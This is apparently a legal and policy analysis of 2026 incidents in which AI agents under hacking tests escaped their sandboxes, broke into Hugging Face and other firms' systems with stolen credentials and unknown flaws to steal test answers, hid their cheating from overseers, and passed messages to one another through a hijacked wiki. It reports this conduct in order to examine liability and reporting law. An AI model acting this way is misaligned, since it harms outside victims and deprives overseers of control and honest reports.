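More is known about a less damaging case, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. The Commission has since confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company disclosed it. If OpenAI waited until its public statement to file, it took much longer than five days.

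The five-day limit may not have applied to the wiki, because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. OpenAI may have filed out of caution, or it may read the definition more broadly than its critics feared. The Next Web calls the filing the first serious incident report of the new enforcement era, which began on August 2. If that is right, OpenAI either told the AI Office about Hugging Face before that date or did so less formally.

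Meta has also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Mission Local reports. Meta refused to sign the code, so the five-day deadline doesn't bind it, and the AI Office would have to argue about what counts as undue delay.

### The exemptions for research and testing

A company can answer all of this by arguing that the AI Act doesn't apply to models under test. Two exemptions are relevant.

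Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption fits a university laboratory better than OpenAI. The research model in the July intrusion was a prototype, but OpenAI builds prototypes partly to learn how to make products, so scientific research was probably not the model's only purpose.

Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market or into service. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes that the intrusion therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. On this view, the law itself creates the gap, because companies run their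 most demanding hacking tests before release.

The Article 2(8) argument is much stronger for the research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the article exempts testing before a model reaches the market and Sol was already on sale in July. OpenAI had introduced Sol as a preview in late June, before making it broadly available, so a lawyer might ask when the first European customer got it. But if Sol was on the European market by July 11, the exemption did not cover tests of it, with or without filters. Sol's part in the intrusion would then be enough to trigger a reporting duty, even though the research model did most of the damage.

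Whether Article 2(8) applies to the other incidents also depends on whether the model had been released. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 were public, so the article does not protect Anthropic in the incidents involving them. It may protect the company in the case of its unreleased prototype, which broke into another company's application. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because only vetted organisations could use it.

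Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's real servers, but OpenAI had intended to keep them in a sandbox. A court would have to decide whether a test becomes a real-world test when the model leaves the laboratory without permission, and the definition was plainly not written with that in mind.

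The Act's preamble, which guides judges but does not bind companies by itself, offers regulators some help. According to the preamble, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect anyone's rights. Systemic-risk models, however, should always be subject to the relevant duties, although the preamble repeats the exclusion for research and prototyping before release.

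The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to state its interpretation, and he wants the Act amended if the exemption proves as broad as critics fear. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

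Uuk's result is sensible, but the legal text only partly supports it. Calling an internal test a market placement stretches ordinary language, and a company facing a fine would argue this in court. The Commission would have a stronger case if a model already on sale took part in the test. It would be harder to act against a laboratory that used only unreleased models in its riskiest tests, which gives laboratories an unfortunate incentive to test that way.

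### What the code adds before release

The code of practice is clearly meant to cover earlier stages, since signatories must judge a model's risks acceptable before they continue to develop or use it. A regulator could reasonably ask how OpenAI reached that judgement when it restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

But the code is only a way to show compliance with the Act, so if Article 2(8) exempts a test from the Act, the code can't make the Act apply. The Commission's view that the systemic-risk duties begin with a model's main training run makes sense for a model intended for customers, but it is less clear what those duties attach to if the model never has customers.

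As Tech Policy Press points out, the Commission's powers to investigate and impose fines began only on August 2, which also limits what the Commission can do about events in July. The code's five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face break-in had passed eight days earlier. If OpenAI had still not reported by August 2, the Commission could argue that the failure was continuing, but a fine seems unlikely if OpenAI reported a few days late in July.

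### Duties that fell on the victims

General cyber-incident law applied to the intrusion more straightforwardly than AI law did, but most of it placed the burden on Hugging Face.

Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for personal data must notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This applies even though there was no human attacker, because the definition of a breach depends on the security failure and its results, and expressly includes accidents, as HSF Kramer explains. If Hugging Face was only storing data for a customer, it had to tell that customer, who would then decide whether to notify the authority.

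Hugging Face is based in the United States but has European users, so the GDPR could apply to some of the data. If it does, the 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach to regulators would run from when Hugging Face became reasonably certain that the breach had affected personal data. The company has not made that date public. It promised to contact any customers or partners whose data the intruder had reached.

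NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, has a faster timetable for significant incidents. An organisation it covers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Hugging Face knew of the intrusion by July 16, so its early warning would have been due by July 17 and the notification by July 19. Whether NIS2 covers the company depends on how a national authority classifies its hosting services. Even if it does, the incident might not count as significant, because the public site kept running and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models.

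In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered organisations to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty depends on a final rule, which CISA in 2025 postponed to May 2026. The draft rule covered organisations in critical sectors that were too large to count as small businesses or that met special criteria. It is doubtful that Hugging Face would qualify, and the company has announced no such report. It did voluntarily contact law enforcement.

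None of these three laws required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. They cover incidents affecting an organisation's own systems or data, so they could have applied to the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, but not to what the agents did afterwards on other people's computers.

This matters most when the victim hasn't noticed the break-in, as in two of those by Claude models. In those cases, any data-breach deadline could start only when Anthropic told the victim. A developer that stays silent therefore delays both its own embarrassment and the date by which the victim has to act.

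California's data-breach law, which KQED cites as a comparison, requires hacked companies to reveal that they have lost people's information, but no equivalent law requires a company to reveal that its AI did the hacking.

### Security rules that protect the model

The security provisions have a similar gap, because their drafters were mostly concerned with theft. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the statute as requiring a developer to describe how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". OpenAI could have fully complied with that provision in July. No public evidence shows that anyone copied or changed its weights, and securing them would not have protected Hugging Face.

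SB 53's provision on internal use comes closer, because it covers a model that gets around the company's oversight. But it refers to catastrophic risks, so the same high threshold of harm applies. A company could decide that stealing test answers from another firm falls well below that threshold and leave it out of the framework.

The EU's rules leave a smaller gap. In July, the agents moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they found one with internet access. A model that can do this might also reach its own weights, so the failure arguably concerned Article 55's security duty even though no weights left the network. The separate duty to reduce systemic risks would be difficult to apply, because the Commission would have to show that a break-in at one firm was evidence of a systemic risk.

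To protect outsiders, legislators could regulate the test environment directly, for example by requiring the kind of containment and monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after the break-ins. If these measures stay voluntary, companies could drop them when a deadline is close.

### Closed doors and hype

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, uses the incidents to argue that regulation must require safeguards for risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as for public releases. The Hugging Face case supports this well. Arnold and Llerena suggest the problem could grow, because developers will usually have stronger models in-house than they have released and will sometimes run them with fewer safeguards. In September, the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing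 and evaluation catch up?* (2026) concluded that frontier AI was exposing the limits of both testing and American governance.

Law professor Kate Klonick (2026), however, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the important point about the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. OpenAI's announcement called the incident "unprecedented", and a company that sells powerful models gains something from a story about how powerful they are.

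Details that emerged later give this argument some support. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe 64 days of ordinary operational failures, from the first warning signs in May until July 29, when OpenAI found a last copy of the research model still running. Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. They think talk of rogue agents helps the company by making managers' decisions look like an accident of nature.

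Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and denies that the agents were really cheating or hacking, since OpenAI had not restricted them properly. That is hard to accept, because the agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter a company's servers. Poor restrictions explain how they could do this, but it was still hacking.

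Toh and Klonick disagree less than their emphases suggest. If the breach was largely a failure of ordinary safety management, that is a reason for governments to inspect what companies do internally, much as they inspect factories. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and passenger flights. They can start without proof that the aircraft was out of control in some deep sense.

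Klonick's warning about wrong fixes applies to California's definition. SB 53 makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived its developer or escaped the developer's control, and people argue about those terms after a dramatic announcement. Arnold and Llerena would keep those triggers but add simpler ones, such as unexpected events and security failures. A rule requiring developers to report when their model enters someone else's system without permission would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without anyone having to decide whether the agents were rogue.

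*Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. His opinion deserves some weight because his company was the victim, but Hugging Face had the monitoring and staff to catch the intruder itself. Existing law did not make OpenAI come forward, and it would have been little help to the smaller organisations that learned of their break-ins only because Anthropic searched its records.

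Strict rules could also make companies less open. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a researcher, Laseter, who wants policy to maximise rapid disclosure and fears that badly designed regulation would discourage voluntary reports. But companies that volunteer information already attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, a full report once the emergency is over, and confidentiality for trade secrets. For less serious events, the state could accept anonymous or combined reports. This would place little burden on an honest company and remove most of the advantage of silence.

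### Official investigations

By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general were investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida had also opened separate inquiries. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served an investigative subpoena, and Florida's had asked a court for a temporary injunction. None of these inquiries is known to have ended in a finding or a penalty. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had asked OpenAI for important records but had received little by September.

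The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies and is working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to MLex. Wilson Sonsini explains that the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only if those don't resolve its concerns. That is a reasonable way to treat a cooperative company, but it makes a quick ruling on Article 2(8) less likely.

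Most of the reporting deadlines depend on what OpenAI knew and when, and no outsider has yet published an independent account of that. The review by METR and Redwood covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers agreed not to examine its safeguards, the extent of the security failures or the quality of the company's own investigation. An official investigator doesn't have to accept such terms. Bonta can demand documents, and the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff, according to Fortune (2026).

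## Autumn 2026: who is liable when no person ordered the hack

By early December 2026, no prosecutor was known to have charged anyone over the break-ins, and no settlement had become public. A nonprofit and the state of California had each sued OpenAI. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya writes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that the agents' conduct would ordinarily be illegal under US federal hacking law if a person had done it. But that law punishes people who intend to enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have intended that.

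### The elements of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, allows both criminal prosecutions and civil suits. A person commits its broadest offence by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term covers practically any machine connected to the internet, including many abroad, so the Australian government's servers probably qualify.

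Access is the easier element, because people have always hacked through programs. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It crashed thousands of computers, doing more harm than he had intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. A developer can't escape the Act just by showing that its software did more harm than anyone wanted. But Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI gave its agents practice machines to attack.

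Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whether access is authorised depends on whether the computer's owner has blocked it. PYMNTS notes that recent precedent has narrowed the Act. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the Act, because he was allowed to use the database. Agents that get in using stolen credentials and unknown software flaws plainly lack authorisation.

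A prosecution would probably fail on state of mind. OpenAI's staff intended access to the practice machines, which was authorised, but did not intend access to Hugging Face. In 1986, Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the access offence because it worried about punishing people who stumble into someone else's files. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be able to show that the accused knew, at the time, why the access was not allowed.

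Separate offences cover damage, which the Act defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Altering a file probably counts as damage, but copying one may not. Some of these offences require only recklessness about the damage, or no fault regarding it, but each still requires an intentional break-in or a knowing transmission of harmful code.

The elements apply differently to three of the summer's cases.

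| Element | Hugging Face | The company Opus 4.7 attacked | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a protected computer | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a public form |
| No authorisation | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because anyone may use the form |
| A person at the developer intended it | No evidence | No evidence; the prompt assumed no internet access | No evidence |
| Information obtained or damage done | Code, data and credentials copied; one repository altered | Credentials and live data obtained | None known |
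| Loss of at least $5,000 | Almost certainly | Likely, if it paid for an investigation | Doubtful |

The last row matters for civil claims. A victim can sue for damages or an injunction if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the breach. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, so it would easily meet that threshold. A victim can also sue over a few other kinds of harm, such as physical injury, without meeting the threshold.

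However, the victim must still show that the defendant violated the Act, which again requires proving intent. The Act also bars civil claims under it for negligent software design, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a complaint about badly trained agents is such a claim. The victim has two years to sue from the date of the hack or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028.

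### Would repetition make the next break-in a crime?

Johnson asked former officials, lawyers and members of Congress how the law applied. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he would not look to the CFAA "as the statute exists today". He seems right, given what is known about the summer's incidents. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) and Alston & Bird (2026) had raised the same difficulty within weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

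Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the defence weakens with each incident. In his view, only the first company could say it didn't know its models would do this, and after several incidents the next one would be at least knowing.

Criminal law usually treats people as knowing about a result if they are practically certain it will follow. In OpenAI's later test for overstepping, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target about half the time when its production safeguards were off. A developer that ran such a model through hundreds of hacking tasks with an open internet connection could hardly claim to be surprised by a break-in. But if the test environment is sealed, a break-in also requires the seal to fail, and the company may honestly believe that it will hold.

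OpenAI's restart on July 7 falls between these cases. The company knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and it had closed the route they used. That looks more like carelessness than acceptance of another break-in. Anthropic's first incidents began in April, before any of this was public, and its staff believed Claude had no internet access. One company's knowledge does not automatically count as another's, though after July every large developer had read the news.

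Kajunju's argument also has to meet the requirement of "intentionally", which is stricter than "knowingly". The Act's offence of knowingly transmitting harmful code doesn't avoid this problem, because it requires the sender to intend the damage. Repetition is therefore better evidence for a civil claim of carelessness than for a charge under the current Act.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. He is right about the conduct. Chris Painter, president of METR, told the same hearing that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Such concealment by a human employee would be strong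 evidence of a guilty mind.

The replacement changes the legal question, though. Courts can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do in their jobs because an employee has intentions that the law can attribute to the employer. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool that cannot be a legal agent. So when Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was real and carried on, that did not mean anyone at Anthropic knew the target was real. Ohm accepts that the need to prove intent limits hacking law, and he used the comparison to argue for changing the law.

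Federal officials have shown little interest in a test case. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). That standard excludes every developer in the summer's incidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more generally that his department would investigate anyone in AI who violates criminal law.

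### The lawsuits in California

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. The suit relies on a state computer-crime law with wider wording than the CFAA. That law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone else's computer "to be accessed". The second phrase fits a company that sets agents running more naturally than the federal wording does, although LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

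Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges actual knowledge or wilful blindness. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber safeguards and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended. Wilful blindness normally means that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after the June alert supports that allegation, though its later investigation and repairs help its defence.

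LASST also cites California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, and the computer-crime law still requires knowledge.

LASST's other difficulty is that it was not hacked itself. Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue directly under the computer-crime law, so LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices that cost them money or property. LASST says the incident diverted its staff and resources. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is not far-fetched.

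The group is seeking an injunction against unauthorised access and unfair practices, but not damages. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". An injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation would add little to existing law. One that required particular containment measures would be more useful, but a judge would need technical help to write it.

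On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the state's own case, accusing OpenAI of unsafe testing. He says its agents escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of missing warnings before the July attack. If Bonta can prove that there were more than 80 escapes, OpenAI will find it much harder to present the Hugging Face attack as a rare accident. But "lost control" could cover anything from a blocked request to a break-in, so the details of the cases matter more than the total.

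OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins. Selective enforcement is a fair complaint, but it is seldom a defence, and a prosecutor with limited staff would sensibly start with the worst case.

Hugging Face, which has the most direct claim, has chosen not to sue, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). Its chief executive has said existing cyber law is probably sufficient, but courts will have fewer chances to test that if victims don't sue.

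### Negligence and its limits

A negligence claim does not require intent. The plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawyers expect most civil suits to be negligence claims, and that more incidents would make the next one easier to call foreseeable. Kajunju's point about repetition applies most strongly to these claims.

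The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that the May paper on ExploitGym gave warning, because it described agents capturing flags through flaws other than the assigned one. The paper is weaker evidence than it looks, because using the wrong flaw on a practice machine is quite different from attacking another company. OpenAI's own records are better evidence, because they show that its agents had taken over an internal service and reached the internet before July 11.

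ABC News reports that Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending an attack but knowing one could happen. Under American law, the keeper of a wild animal is usually liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked. No court has yet applied that rule to hacking agents.

Even a careless developer may not have to pay for all the losses it causes. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse compensation for financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied this rule against businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby. Hugging Face's main known costs were staff time and specialists' fees, so OpenAI would probably rely on the same rule. Hugging Face might do better with a contract claim, since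 OpenAI was its customer.

American product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product, might also apply. But Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that courts developed it for physical goods. It is also hard to apply to a research model that a company never sold, because no product on the market harmed the victim.

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

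### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving criminal intent. On October 14, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The commission asked about security incidents and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and privacy policies. It plans to make senior executives testify.

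FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson regards agents as tools whose owners are responsible for what they do. He has said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This reasoning fits a customer who orders an attack, but it fits OpenAI less well because its staff told the agents to solve a test and never told them to enter Hugging Face.

Ferguson's record may also make an unfairness case harder. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that two years ago Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, because he thought the agency had stretched its power over unfair practices, and that the commission later cancelled the order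 under his leadership. The main victim of the July intrusion was a company, and most of the consumers concerned are Hugging Face's users, who have not reported much injury.

A deception case could be easier if a company told customers that its testing was safe when it knew otherwise. That may be why the FTC wants the marketing materials. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, although some people told Johnson that it could fine developers. It obtains an order first, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

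State attorneys general have similar consumer-protection laws, and many do allow penalties for a first violation. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama used its law to subpoena OpenAI over its safety controls. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice has also served a subpoena, a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. Delaware has unusual influence because it also oversees the nonprofit foundation behind the company.

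### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has much the same gap as the CFAA. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to do something with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, which helps prosecutors against a hacker who attacks at random but not against a tester who believes all the targets are practice machines.

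A more serious British offence covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. UK AISI's July incident is a harder case than OpenAI's in one respect, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and its staff would have had less reason to be surprised that an agent contacted real people. Still, they gave the agents limits, and there is no sign that anyone knew in advance of the attempt to plant malicious code. The Act creates no civil claim, so a British victim would have to use other law, such as negligence.

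The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require claimants to prove fault. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also ease the burden of proof if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

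The directive would still do little for most of the summer's victims, even if it had applied in time:

- Only natural persons can claim for their own harm, so Hugging Face could not.
- They can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count, and neither does purely financial loss.
- Copied data is neither destroyed nor corrupted.
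- A manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, as with OpenAI's research model.

The directive is more useful for a future accident with a released model. If a customer's agent entered a hospital's network and a patient died as a result, the family could claim against the developer without showing that it was careless. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of restoring its systems. It would have to rely on a contract or ordinary national liability law, because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

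### What the law does for testers

Security researchers have feared the CFAA for decades, because a person who looks for flaws in someone else's system does much of what a criminal does. In 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy, which Bailey helped develop, telling its prosecutors not to prosecute people for good-faith security research. The policy protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer.

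The policy gives researchers no legal right, and the department can change it. It also does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. For AI testers, the more immediate worry is often the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards. A researcher who breaks them can lose an account and possibly be sued. After *Van Buren*, tricking a chatbot into a forbidden answer is probably not unauthorised access, because the user is allowed to type to it. But the point is unsettled, and the risk of a court case may deter researchers from running small academic studies.

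Twenty-three AI experts proposed legal and technical protection for good-faith testing in March 2024, according to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts for testing. The EU's code of practice has since adopted part of this idea by forbidding signatories to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act as passed has no defence for researchers, though a minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering one.

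These measures protect a tester from the owner of the system under test, but they don't protect a developer whose own test harms someone else. OpenAI needed no permission to attack its practice machines. Its agents entered Hugging Face to steal answers, not to improve Hugging Face's security, so the Justice Department's policy doesn't cover the break-in. Neither OpenAI's terms nor any promise it made to outside researchers can waive Hugging Face's rights.

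This is a reasonable limit on protection. A company that saves money on containment should not be able to pass the cost to a stranger by calling the activity a safety test. Wider immunity would also reward the wrong behaviour, since the developer chooses the environment and the victim doesn't know about the test.

Outside testers are in a more difficult position. They may run a developer's model in an environment that the two companies set up together, as Irregular did for Anthropic, and a misunderstanding between them can expose both to liability. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI cases alike, because different failures of control caused them. A court would need to know who was responsible for the internet connection and who was supposed to monitor the run. The companies can agree by contract which of them pays, but the victim can still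 sue both.

Testers may also face official demands for evidence. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's investigation covers METR, which helped review the Hugging Face intrusion. A demand for documents doesn't mean METR did anything wrong, and its records could be valuable. But answering one takes legal help and time, and a small nonprofit has less of both than OpenAI does. A legal safe harbour against lawsuits by developers would not reduce that burden.

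### Proposals to change the hacking law

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the start of October. It would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

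The bill's section on developers would have covered the July intrusion much better than the present Act. A company that runs ExploitGym is measuring how well its model can hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that the model can. The phrase "should have known" also prevents a company from protecting itself by not testing. The dispute would then be over whether the safeguards were reasonable. Courts are used to answering that question, and OpenAI's records would help them settle it.

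That standard is severe for a criminal law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley described his plan in terms of "reckless" design. Recklessness normally means that people were aware of a risk and ignored it, but "should have known" can cover someone who never thought about the risk. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and it would be fairer to reserve prison for the people who saw the warnings. A careless developer could still owe compensation.

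Ohm has suggested dividing liability differently. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he would let people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA for an agent's attack, and would impose strict liability (liability without fault) for death or serious physical injury. Liu reports that Ohm also urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, victims would not have to argue about what counts as good containment. But the cases of 2026 caused no known physical injury, so most victims would still have to prove fault or rely on the new right to sue.

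Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". Neutrality makes practical sense, because a statute that names AI agents would have to define them, and lawyers would soon argue about whether an automated script containing a language model qualifies. A law that described the technology of 2026 might also go out of date quickly.

Congress could avoid the problem by describing the conduct instead. For example, it could copy California's words and cover anyone who causes a computer to be accessed without permission, then add recklessness as a sufficient state of mind. That would cover both worms and AI agents. But it would also cover a student whose badly written scanning program accessed the wrong network by mistake, and critics already considered the CFAA too broad. The Hawley and Murphy bill is narrower because it names the technology.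 A neutral amendment would need a clear exception for good-faith research, or a limit to organisations that knowingly run software capable of breaking into computers.

*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some House Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. That criticism fits consumer-protection law, under which the FTC began investigating months before it demanded any documents, but it fits the CFAA poorly because prosecutors would first need evidence that someone intended the break-in.

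## 2026: open-weight models, builders of attack tools and developers in other countries

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said it would make the model's weights public by July 27. On July 23, the British and American testing bodies published an assessment of how well K3 could hack. Neither body had any power over the release, and Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

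### Why an open release is final

When UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in the spring, OpenAI could update them for everyone at once, because customers used the model on computers that OpenAI controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't update every copy this way. It also can't watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. A government recall would also have little effect. The EU's AI Office might get Moonshot to close its European service, but copies on private computers would keep working.

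Open-weight models are trained to refuse some requests, but UK AISI warns that users can often undo that training easily. Some recent models rarely refuse even with that training intact. DeepSeek's V4 Pro declined a few hacking tasks at first, then attempted them when the testers tried again. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

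The developer of a closed model can respond to a worrying test result by adding filters or by releasing the model to only a few customers at first, and can relax these limits later. The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that anyone may eventually use the model's full ability. It can try to leave dangerous skills out during training, but UK AISI says no current approach guarantees safety. Otherwise, the main precaution is to keep the weights private, and a test before release is useful only if someone is willing or able to withhold them.

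Keeping model weights private also has drawbacks. Organisations can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion after commercial models had refused to help.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

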